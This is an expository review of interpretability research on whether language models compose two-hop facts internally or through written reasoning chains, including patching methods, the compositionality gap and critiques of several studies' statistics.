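# Where multi-hop reasoning happens in language models: written chains or internal composition

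## Two-hop questions and the two ways of studying them

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, and the first supplies the subject of the second. An example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Someone could answer it by looking up the song to find John Lennon, then looking up Lennon to find Yoko Ono. The question never names Lennon, although he is the only link between the two facts.

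A large language model, a neural network that continues a text by predicting it one small piece at a time, can reach the answer "Yoko Ono" in two ways. It can first write out intermediate steps, such as "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", and then answer. This is called a written chain, or chain of thought. It can also answer straight away, in which case any joining of the two facts has to happen in the numbers inside the network. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

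Researchers study the two routes in two ways. Some change only the prompt and compare how many answers are right with and without a written chain. Others read or overwrite the network's internal numbers while it processes the question.

### The running example

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, put the question as an unfinished sentence, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and let the model complete it. They write a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and another entity, and the sentence composes two of these:

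(e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)

(e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

The shared entity e2 is the bridge entity. Finding it is the first hop, and getting from it to e3 is the second hop.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the same notation earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They treat each relation as a function, so the whole question becomes r2(r1(e1)). Because a function returns one value, they use only facts where the second entity is the only possible one or the best known. The Imagine example relies on the "best known" condition because Lennon married twice.

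### A transformer in outline

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though other models split text differently. The model turns the token at each position in the sequence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then revise these vectors, one layer at a time. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

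Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the work of a layer as a sum:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, a is what attention adds, and m is what the feed-forward part of the layer adds. Attention gathers information only from the previous layer's hidden states at the same and earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the feed-forward part as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the incoming vector retrieve stored content.

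After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one next-token prediction. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again. Each model has a fixed number of layers. The smaller Llama models that Biran and colleagues examined have 32, and the largest has 80.

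Recalling even a single fact takes several stages. Geva and colleagues studied completions such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: Apple) in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the end of its name. Information about the relation, here ownership, then moves to the final position. In the upper layers, attention at the final position extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. They observed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions.

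### Why writing the bridge down should help

A two-hop question requires two such lookups in a row. Suppose that a 32-layer model has a usable representation of Lennon only after layer 12. If the model answers without writing out intermediate steps, 20 layers remain for the second lookup, and those may be the wrong layers for it. Recalling a fact begins with early layers adding information about the subject to its representation, and those layers have already run by the time Lennon is represented. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact about Lennon stored only in layer 5 can't be retrieved at layer 13.

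Moving to a later position does not solve the problem, because at any layer a position can read only what earlier positions held one layer below. What the model works out at layer 12 is available at later positions from layer 13 up, but never at lower layers. It can get back to layer 1 only through the output, when the model emits a token and that token is fed back in as input. Once the words "John Lennon" are in the text, the second hop is a one-hop question about John Lennon, with every layer available.

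Biran and colleagues suspect that many silent answers go wrong this way, with the model "running out" of layers. They tested the idea by back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also covers theory on the limits of depth. It cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that a standard transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems whose computation grows with the input, such as deciding whether two points in a network connect. It also cites Saunshi and colleagues (2025), who showed that a transformer with enough layers can silently simulate a given number of written steps. Neither result should carry much weight for two-hop questions, because two hops make a short chain and nothing in the theory rules out a silent answer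 to the Imagine question from an 80-layer model. The location of the facts does matter for two hops, but that argument depends on an assumption about where the model stores them. A model that stored its facts about Lennon in both early and late layers could easily do the second hop silently.

### The compositionality gap

If the depth argument is right, a model can know both facts and still miss the two-hop answer. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, gave a name to how often that happens:

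compositionality gap = (questions with both single facts right and the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both single facts right)

If a model knows both facts for 500 two-hop questions and answers 300 of them correctly, its compositionality gap is 40%. The remaining 60% is its latent composability, provided that the prompt allowed no written chain. Some later papers describe the gap more loosely. *Composition Collapse* (2026), for example, describes it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. That drop is a different quantity because it can include questions the model gets wrong because it doesn't know the facts, which the compositionality gap excludes.

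In the original measurements, which are now dated, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's models from 2020 onward, on questions about celebrities and general knowledge. Bigger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their two-hop answers improved more slowly, and the gap did not shrink with size. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) concludes that reasoning ability does not depend on model size.

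Later numbers do not bear that out. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer model families:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
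| GPT-4o to the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

So size does help, with diminishing returns, since they found no improvement between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. The reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens to reason before answering, so their figures show the gap that remains when a model can write out its reasoning, and are little evidence about latent reasoning. All the values pool four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two of the tasks concern facts about the world (the capital of the country where a park lies, and the birth year of a book's author). The others are translating a word's antonym into Spanish and adding 100 to a number before doubling it. Pooling hides large differences between tasks. Across the full set of tasks, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100%.

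*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. Together the models missed one of 120 single-fact questions, yet each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions right in the first phrasing. They typically stopped after the first hop and answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Training after pretraining also affects composition. *Composition Collapse* found differences of more than 40 percentage points in composition between training recipes, among models that knew the single facts equally well.

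Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask. The prompt leads the model to write and answer follow-up questions, such as "Who performed Imagine?", one at a time before giving the final answer. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. According to the same 2024 survey, self-ask beat an ordinary written chain by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-hop questions.

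Most of the benefit of a written chain comes from writing anything at all. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, of 25.1 for direct prompting and 59.5 with a written chain on Bamboogle, a question set by Press and colleagues. In two further comparisons, the score rose from 36.5 to 56.9 and from 31.0 to 54.8. The scores include questions where the model lacks one of the facts, so part of the gain may come from recalling single facts better and not from combining them better.

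### Instruments that work through the prompt

A researcher can get a model to write out a chain by showing it worked examples, instructing it to think step by step, or supplying the sub-questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tried the last two on cases where a model had answered both sub-questions correctly but the two-hop question wrongly, which happened at rates of up to 18%. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) found that GPT-3 did better with a chain than without one, and clearly better still when people had written the sub-questions. But supplying the sub-questions does part of the task for the model, which no longer has to work out which fact to find first.

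To prevent a written chain, experimenters use prompts that leave no room for one. Khandelwal and Pavlick show the model ten examples in which the answer directly follows "A:", then ask a new question in the same form. An unfinished sentence, like the one Biran and colleagues use, has much the same effect. The experimenter still has to check the output, because a completion such as "John Lennon's second wife, Yoko Ono" includes the bridge entity.

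A model may also give a correct silent answer without using the bridge entity, through a shortcut such as a memorised link between Imagine and Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues check for this by removing the first relation, which leaves the nonsensical "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answers Yoko Ono, they discard the question.

### Instruments that work on the hidden states

**Logit lens.** The writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020. The researcher takes a hidden state h from an intermediate layer and passes it through W, the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer:

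p = softmax(W · h)

The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, and p then holds one for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had skipped all its remaining layers. If "John" ranks high in the hidden state at "Imagine" after some middle layer, that is a sign of the bridge entity. The lens reads one token at a time and works poorly on early layers. A more flexible method is Patchscopes, from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. It puts the hidden state into a different prompt, one that leads the model to describe in words whatever entity the state represents. (They also tried it as a remedy for two-hop errors.)

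In **attention knockout**, Geva and colleagues block attention from one position to another by setting the corresponding entry in the attention mask to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. They do this over a window of neighbouring layers and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. In their single-fact experiments, blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For the Imagine sentence, the obvious link to cut is the one from the final "is" back to "Imagine". A drop in the answer's probability shows that information used to produce the answer travels over that link in those layers, but it does not identify that information.

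**Activation patching.** Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen hidden state with the saved one.
3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
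4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The direction of the copying determines what the experiment tests. Denoising copies a state from a run that gives the right answer into a run with an altered prompt, and tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Noising copies a state from the altered run into the good one, and tests whether the answer needs the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two components can do a job alone, restoring one is enough, but noising one changes nothing. If the job needs both, noising either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect.

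### Decodable, used, sufficient

With these instruments a researcher can support three different claims about the bridge entity, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the bridge is *decodable*, meaning that someone can read "John Lennon" out of a hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a classifier may read a property off hidden states very accurately even if the model doesn't use that property, and Khandelwal and Pavlick concede the same for the logit lens. Information can be present in a hidden state and never reach the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions lens readings that contained facts a model had been instructed not to reveal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that in Patchscopes, the layers that run after the transfer can add knowledge, so a successful reading does not guarantee that the original state held all the information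 read out. For two-hop questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) sums up earlier work on model internals as showing that the higher layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

To show that the model *uses* the bridge, a researcher has to alter it and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the researcher overwrites the hidden state at "Imagine" with one from a sentence about another singer's song, and the answer changes to that singer's spouse. This doesn't prove that the model used the bridge, because the patch replaced everything the state held about the song, including any memorised link from Imagine to Ono. A shortcut would produce the same change. A useful control is to patch in another of Lennon's songs, which should leave the answer unchanged if the model goes through Lennon. A negative result is also hard to interpret because, as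 Heimersheim and Nanda describe, backup components can take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one case, they made up for about 70% of the loss.

A hidden state is *sufficient* if inserting it produces the answer. If inserting a state that represents Lennon into a run that lacked one produces "Yoko Ono", then the remaining layers can do the second hop from that state. They may not do so in an ordinary run, where the state may appear too late or the model may answer by another path. Yang and colleagues note that the two-hop pathway they look for need not be the one that mostly determines the output. Changing only one direction within a hidden state can mislead in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a direction can combine a component that distinguishes the two prompts but has no later effect with an unrelated component that does affect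 the output. The patch then produces the expected answer, although the model does not normally compute it that way.

### Eliciting an answer and locating a computation

Biran and colleagues say that prompting for a written chain would be a far more effective way to get correct answers than their own method, but they wanted to find where in the network the two hops take place.

If a model misses the Imagine question silently but gets it right when it can write out its steps, the improvement doesn't show why the silent run failed. The model may never have retrieved Lennon, retrieved him too late, or retrieved him in time but not used him. Writing down the bridge would fix all three problems. A better score also doesn't show that the model needed sound reasoning to imitate. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, worked examples with invalid reasoning still gave a Bamboogle score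 of 56.4, compared with 59.5 for valid ones.

Researchers can study hidden states only with access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most leading models do not give to outsiders. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested. A written chain does not eliminate hidden computation, since the model still needs forward passes to produce the words "John Lennon".

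## Patching and written chains tested on the same questions

In their Patchscopes paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared three ways of getting a model to answer the same two-hop questions. The model answered 19.57% correctly without help, 35.71% after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and 50% when the researchers moved one of its hidden states by hand. The patch scored higher than writing out the steps, but the rules of the comparison favoured it and the test was small.

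### How a Patchscope works

A Patchscope is activation patching between two prompts that can differ completely. The hidden state at position i after layer ℓ of the source run replaces the one at position i\* after layer ℓ\* of the target run:

x_target(i\*, ℓ\*) ← f(x_source(i, ℓ))

The function f can adjust the vector during the transfer, which helps when the two runs use different models. With a single model, f usually leaves the vector unchanged. The logit lens is the special case where ℓ\* is the last layer, so no computation remains after the transfer.

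The target prompt determines what the researcher learns. To find out which entity a state represents, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that listed names with short descriptions ("Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor") and ended in a bare "x". They replaced the state at the "x" with the one they were studying, and the model then wrote a description in the same style. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", states from the first two layers of the model Vicuna 13B produced "Country in the United Kingdom". States from layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of a royal title, and the state from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself.

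### The Visual Basic example

For two-hop questions, the target prompt is one half of the question. Take "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", where the bridge entity is Microsoft and the answer is Satya Nadella. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "the company that created Visual Basic" and save the hidden state at the last token after layer ℓ. This state probably represents Microsoft.
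2. Run the model on "The current CEO of" and overwrite the state at "of" after layer ℓ\* with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue for up to 20 tokens, and count the answer as correct if "Satya Nadella" appears anywhere in them.
4. Repeat for every combination of ℓ and ℓ\*.

In practice, the researchers kept the whole question and changed the attention mask so that tokens in one half could not attend to tokens in the other, which has the same effect. The transplanted vector was the only link between the two halves.

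Patching worked best when the target layer was between 6 and 16, and on average it worked better when the target layer was no higher than the source layer. The depth argument predicts this pattern, because a state moved down to layer 10 can use the layers above it for the second hop. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest a slightly different reason why patching fails at late target layers. By then, the model may have already processed the relation "CEO of" and copied the result to the last position, so the company arrives too late to be combined with it. The patch also erases whatever the position "of" had gathered about the relation, and the model would have to collect it again from "The current CEO" in the few layers left. We therefore can't tell from this pattern whether late patches fail because too few layers remain to look up Microsoft's CEO or because the request for a CEO was lost.

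### Which questions the model faced

The researchers generated 1,104 two-hop questions by joining single facts from an existing dataset. They kept a question only if Vicuna 13B produced the right answer for each fact within 20 tokens, which left 46, or about 4%.

These 46 are much less varied than the Visual Basic example suggests. Thirty-three start from a food, use its country of origin as the bridge, and ask for that country's largest city (11), capital (10), language (9) or currency (3). Only seven go from a product through its maker to a chief executive, and the other six are about people's parents.

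Food questions are open to shortcuts. Sushi, for example, is strongly associated with the word "Japanese", so a state that represents only sushi might lead the model to the right language without representing Japan. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the first relation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report no such filter, and transplanting a state transfers its associations as well as any bridge entity it represents.

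### Whether the comparison is fair

Patching was allowed many more attempts per question than the written chain. A question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers produced the answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so there were 1,600 pairs, and the experimenters could identify a successful pair only by checking its output against the correct answer. Patching's 50% is therefore the most that any single pair could have scored across the 46 questions.

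With so many attempts, some patches can succeed by luck. If a meaningless patch had a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing the right answer, and the 1,600 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 55% of the questions. The figure would be lower in practice, because neighbouring layers hold similar states and the attempts are therefore not independent. A control could measure the success rate from luck by patching in states from unrelated phrases, with the same 1,600 attempts per question. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a similar control in a related experiment on 32 arithmetic word problems. Its main test copied activations from a run with a written chain into a run without one, and its control inserted randomly generated activations instead. Another remedy would be to choose the best layer pair on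 half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

The model had one attempt at the written chain, also limited to 20 tokens. A chain such as "Visual Basic was created by Microsoft. The CEO of Microsoft is Satya Nadella" would use most of that limit, and a model that began with a remark about the task would reach the limit before giving the answer. The instruction also came before an unfinished sentence, which a model can complete directly, so some of the 35.71% may come from answers with no intermediate step.

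The patch also relied on knowing where the question divides. With the same knowledge, someone could ask the model in text which company created Visual Basic, paste the reply into "The current CEO of", and ask again. This procedure should score close to 100%, because the model had to answer both halves correctly for a question to be among the 46 selected. Passing the intermediate result as a vector therefore gets about half as many correct answers as passing it as text would.

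The chain's score of 35.71% also doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 46. Nine correct answers would give 19.57% and 23 would give 50%, but 16 would give 34.78% and 17 would give 36.96%. The score does match 15 out of 42 or 10 out of 28, so the researchers may have scored the chain on fewer questions, but they don't mention doing so. On their project page, Ghandeharioun and colleagues give only the plain and patched scores.

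Even if the questions and rules matched, 46 questions would be too few to rank the two methods. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 64% for 23 out of 46, and about 23% to 51% for 15 out of 42.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues make several of these reservations themselves. They call the experiment a proof of concept, say they did not intend it to compete with written chains, and acknowledge using their knowledge of how the questions were constructed. They add that the two methods may not be directly comparable even if the best positions were known in advance. A written chain adds computation with every token, while a patch with a known layer pair needs only a fixed number of runs. The experiment supports the modest claim that, for some questions Vicuna 13B fails when it reads them whole, a vector from one half is enough for it to complete the other.

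### Auto-Patch: one layer pair for every question

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) introduced Auto-Patch, a version of patching that doesn't require dividing the question by hand. It also doesn't require searching for a layer pair that works, because it copies from layer 15 into layer 8 for every question. They tested it with LLaMA 2 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, such as "What award was received by the person who authored Missing Person?"

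The model first processes the question normally. For each position, a classifier labels the hidden state after layer 15 yes or no. In a second run, each state labeled yes replaces the layer-8 state at the same position, and the model continues from there to an answer.

| LLaMA 2 7B on 1,024 questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain | 18.45% |
| Auto-Patch (mean of three runs) | 23.63% |
| Written chain | 27.44% |

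Patching thus answered about 53 more questions correctly than the plain run, and the chain answered about 92 more. With the layer pair fixed, the chain did better than patching, the reverse of the result in the Patchscopes experiment. Jan and colleagues do not describe filtering for questions where the model knows both single facts, so the absolute scores depend partly on what it knows.

To train the classifier, they patched one position at a time and recorded whether the model then answered correctly, which it did in 23% of 24,912 trials. They fitted a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points, to predict the outcome from the 4,096 numbers in the patched state. As they describe the dataset, the label records only whether the final answer was right. A question that the model gets right without a patch could therefore be labelled correct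 at nearly every position, and the classifier may have learned to recognise easy questions as much as useful patches.

The classifier was right on 81% of the test trials, but always predicting no would have been right on 76%. The precision and recall that Jan and colleagues report imply that it predicted yes on only about one test trial in six. When they used it to answer questions, however, it predicted yes at all but one or two positions per question. The exceptions were typically the marker that begins the text, a symbol for unknown text, or a full stop. They do not explain this change, but a difference in how they prepared the data for the two uses might account for it.

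In the Visual Basic example, the experimenter picks the state most likely to hold the bridge entity and places it where it can be used for the second hop. Auto-Patch instead copies the states at nearly every position after layer 15 and runs them through layers 9 to 15 again before continuing to layer 32. The 32-layer model therefore behaves much like a 39-layer one in which seven layers run twice. This may help with the second hop, but it may equally help the model recall a single obscure fact or interpret the question.

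*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) similarly explains back-patching, the related method from Biran and colleagues. It proposes that putting deeper states into shallow layers compensates for weak recall there and makes the model more likely to recall entities further along the chain. If so, the gain doesn't require the model to complete the first hop and then use the resulting bridge entity to start the second. Auto-Patch's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit rerouting.

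Jan and colleagues probably did not keep training and test questions separate. The classifier was trained on trials from the same 1,024 questions used for the final scores. Its test set contains 4,983 trials, 20% of the total, and they mention no division by question. If they split the trials at random, nearly every question contributed some positions to training, with labels that depend on the correct answer. The overlap may have done little harm here, because the classifier predicts "yes" for almost every trial and so could gain little from memorising particular questions.

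Jan and colleagues report no comparison between their classifier and a simple rule that copies every position except the first. If that rule also scored about 23.6%, the classifier would contribute nothing. They say their classifier beat random yes-or-no decisions, but they give no score for the random version.

### Repairs that start from the bridge entity

Two other methods supply the bridge entity, or a prompt that names it, and so test only what happens after the first hop.

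Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, worked with two GPT-2 models. One of their prompts is "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", with the bridge entity "The Great Barrier Reef". They turned the tokens of that name into a vector B by running the model's output vocabulary matrix in reverse, and added it to what attention contributes at one layer:

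a(ℓ) + τ · B

The number τ sets the strength of the injection. In this example, the probability of "Australia" rose by 189%.

The researchers tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 and reported the best combination for each model and dataset, chosen on the same questions that they scored. This problem is milder than in the Patchscopes experiment, because a single setting was used for a whole dataset. The highest average gain was 424%, for the smaller GPT-2 on 1,000 automatically generated prompts, but the model's average probability for the right answer had started at only 0.00086, and a 424% gain on that figure gives about 0.0045. The model did no better when the prompt named the bridge entity (0.0007), so it seems not to have known the second fact for most of these prompts. On 106 handwritten prompts, where the model knew more, the best settings gave gains of 45% for the smaller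 model and 68% for the larger.

Sakarvadia and colleagues included the control that the Patchscopes experiment lacks. On the hand-written prompts, injecting common words at the best settings lowered the right answer's probability by 4% to 10% on average, so the content of the injection clearly matters. But "Great Barrier Reef" is associated with "Australia" in any sentence, so some of the gain could come from the name alone, without a second hop.

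Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, permanently changed the model's weights instead. Their method, CREME, starts from a two-hop question that the model gets wrong although it knows both facts. For example, LLaMA-2-7B completed "The country that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin belongs to is" with France, which fits Dupin, a fictional French detective, but not his creator, Edgar Allan Poe. The researchers then ran the second-hop question, which names Poe, and copied the output of one component at a time from that run into the two-hop run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the right answer's probability most, on average over many such questions.

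CREME then edits the attention output matrix W at the chosen layer. If k is the matrix's input on the two-hop question and v its output on the second-hop question, the edited matrix must satisfy Wᵀk = v while changing its outputs on other text as little as possible. After the edit, the model answered "United States of America" to rephrased versions of the Dupin question. Its answer about the city where Dupin's creator died also changed from Paris to Baltimore, although the edit had used only the question about his country.

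The Baltimore answer suggests that the edit brought in Poe himself. The averages for LLaMA-2-7B are less clear. The right answer's probability rose by 1,700% on the edited questions, but by only 127% on questions that shared the first hop but asked for something else. On unrelated questions, the edited question's answer became 86% more probable. The gap was wider in the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B, with increases of 361% on the questions that shared the first hop and 124% on the unrelated ones. Attention at the last token is also where Geva and colleagues found that models extract the answer to single-fact questions. The vector v may therefore already contain "United States", and much of what CREME transfers may be the answer rather than the bridge entity.

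Li and colleagues also tried memory injection and the two-hop Patchscope on their own questions. They counted how often the right answer became more probable than the wrong answer that the model had originally given:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B | OpenAlpaca-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| Two-hop Patchscope | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Memory injection | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| CREME | 87.5% | 95.3% |

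The Patchscope slightly worsened the results because it also raised the probability of the wrong answers. This is compatible with the 50% on Vicuna 13B, since the two tests used different models, questions and scores. But the Vicuna test counted a question as solved if any of 1,600 settings worked, and the method brought no net improvement when other researchers tested it, so it has not yet been shown to repair two-hop reasoning reliably.

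### What a higher score says about location

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of a successful patch, which is that the patched state carries information the model needs for the task. In the Visual Basic case, the experimenters had separated the two hops before the model read anything, and had chosen where the result of one would enter the other. The success therefore does not show where the model joins the hops in a whole question, or whether it joins them at all. Success in early-to-middle layers does show that a second lookup can start there, which makes a late first hop a plausible cause of failure. Researchers would still have to show that the first hop comes late in the questions the model gets wrong.

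A higher score with a written chain is even weaker evidence of where the reasoning happens, because writing down "Microsoft" helps no matter what went wrong in the silent run. *Layer-Order Inversion* argues that accounts based on layer-by-layer circuits cannot easily explain why written steps help.

The ranking of the two methods also doesn't show where the reasoning happens. Even if patching had beaten the chain in a fair comparison, that would have shown that a well-placed vector helps more than 20 tokens of text, and a model could benefit from either without ever combining the facts internally on its own. Locating the reasoning requires running the model on the whole question and tracking when the bridge entity appears at each position and whether the answer depends on it.

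## Finding the two hops inside open models

To trace a whole two-hop question through a model's layers, researchers use open models such as Llama, Pythia and GPT-J, whose weights anyone can download. Two studies from 2024 found signs that the model, as expected, first finds the bridge entity and then uses it to find the answer. A 2026 study disputes that the order is so regular.

### Measuring each hop separately

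Yang and colleagues tested for each hop separately and then counted how often both occurred. They ran 45,595 prompts of 52 types on three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop they defined an entity recall score. It applies the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'":

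EntRec(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W), taken at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here x is the hidden state after some layer, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output step, and W is the output vocabulary matrix. A higher score means "Stevie" would be a more likely next token if the model stopped at that layer.

Some names score high in any sentence, so the researchers compared prompts in pairs. They replaced the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the description no longer referred to Wonder. They counted how often the original prompt scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

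At the best layer of the smallest model, the original prompt scored higher than a version with a different song in 71% of cases, and higher than a version with a different relation in 63%. In the largest model, the figures were 78% and 76%. Changing the relation guards better against shortcuts because both prompts still contain "Superstition", so any direct association between the song and Wonder affects both scores. Such associations may explain the eight-point difference in the smallest model, which shrinks to two points in the largest.

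For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's output on the two-hop prompt (p2) with its output on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (p1). Their consistency score is

CnstScore = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

where H is the cross-entropy, which grows as one probability distribution becomes a worse prediction of the other. The score is higher when the two outputs agree. Because it measures agreement and not accuracy, a model that is wrong about Wonder's mother can still score well by giving the same wrong name both times.

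An intervention joins the two scores. The researchers moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

x̂(α) = x + α · ∇EntRec(x)

They then calculated whether the consistency score rises or falls as α increases from zero. A rise means a slightly stronger "Stevie" brings the answer closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names Wonder. In a model with random weights, the score rose for half of the prompts.

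In the trained models, consistency rose for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts at the best layer, from the smallest model to the largest. The paper therefore concludes that there is substantial evidence for the first hop and moderate evidence for the second, and that only the first hop improves with size. Both tests succeeded together for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But if the tests succeeded independently, at their separate rates of 71% and 64%, both would succeed for about 45% of prompts. The combined figure is therefore little evidence that the model uses the first hop to perform the second.

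Success rates varied widely by type of question. For prompts about who leads the country with a given national anthem, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models. Of the 52 types, the number with first-hop success above 80% grew with model size, reaching 38 in one comparison, while the number with second-hop success above 80% fell from 10 to 5.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the weak second hop could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size in the GPT-3 family. But Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap does shrink with size in Llama 3, so the explanation can't hold for models in general. Yang and colleagues also say their test may underestimate how much latent reasoning takes place, because it changes only one position after one layer and uses only the first token of the name.

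In the smallest model, whose layers run from 0 to 31, the second-hop effect was largest after layer 30. A change made there can reach the end of the prompt only through the attention in layer 31. That leaves very little room to look up Wonder's mother, so this result fits the two-hop interpretation poorly.

### Following the bridge through the sentence

Biran and colleagues asked where each entity first appears. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from the public database Wikidata and tested six models on them: LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. They applied the shortcut filter that drops the first relation and another that drops the first entity. For example, they discarded a question if the model completed "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono, because it might only be naming a popular person. This left between 70,334 and 74,056 questions for each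 model.

For each model, they sampled two groups from the remaining questions: those where the model answered both the first hop and the two-hop question correctly, and those where it knew both single facts but answered the two-hop question incorrectly. Each group had between 172 and 656 questions.

They examined two positions. The first is the end of the first entity ("Imagine"), where the model has read enough to work out that the sentence is about Lennon. The second is the end of the prompt ("is"), where it has to produce the answer. They put the hidden states from each position into a Patchscope that names the entity a state represents. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

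| Entity and position | Correct: decoded | Correct: mean first layer | Failed: decoded | Failed: mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge at end of first entity | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| Bridge at end of prompt | 37% | 14.3 | 25% | 15.3 |
| Answer at end of prompt | 74% | 13.5 | 40% | 17.2 |

When the model answers correctly, Lennon tends to appear at "Imagine" several layers before Ono appears at "is". This order holds on average in all six models and is the main evidence that they complete the first hop before the second.

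At "is" itself, Ono appears slightly earlier than Lennon on average in three of the six models, including this one. If the model carried Lennon there and then looked up his spouse, Lennon should appear first. But each average covers only the questions where the Patchscope found that entity, so the two averages come from different sets of questions and don't show the order for any single question.

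The decoding test is also lenient. Biran and colleagues inserted each hidden state at every layer of the Patchscope prompt and sampled three continuations each time, which gives 96 attempts per state in a 32-layer model. A single mention of the entity counted as a success. The paper doesn't report how often an unrelated entity, such as another singer, appeared, so the rate of chance matches is unknown. This leniency may help explain why the Patchscope found the right answer at "is" in 40% of the questions that LLaMA 3 8B got wrong. Alternatively, the model may have had the answer there and failed to output it.

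*Hopping Too Late* is named for the idea that the first hop finishes too late in the questions a model misses. The evidence for this is strongest in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge appears three layers later in failures than in successes. The delay is about two layers in LLaMA 3 70B, one in Pythia 12B and almost zero in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures. A late first hop is therefore a plausible cause of failure in only some of these models.

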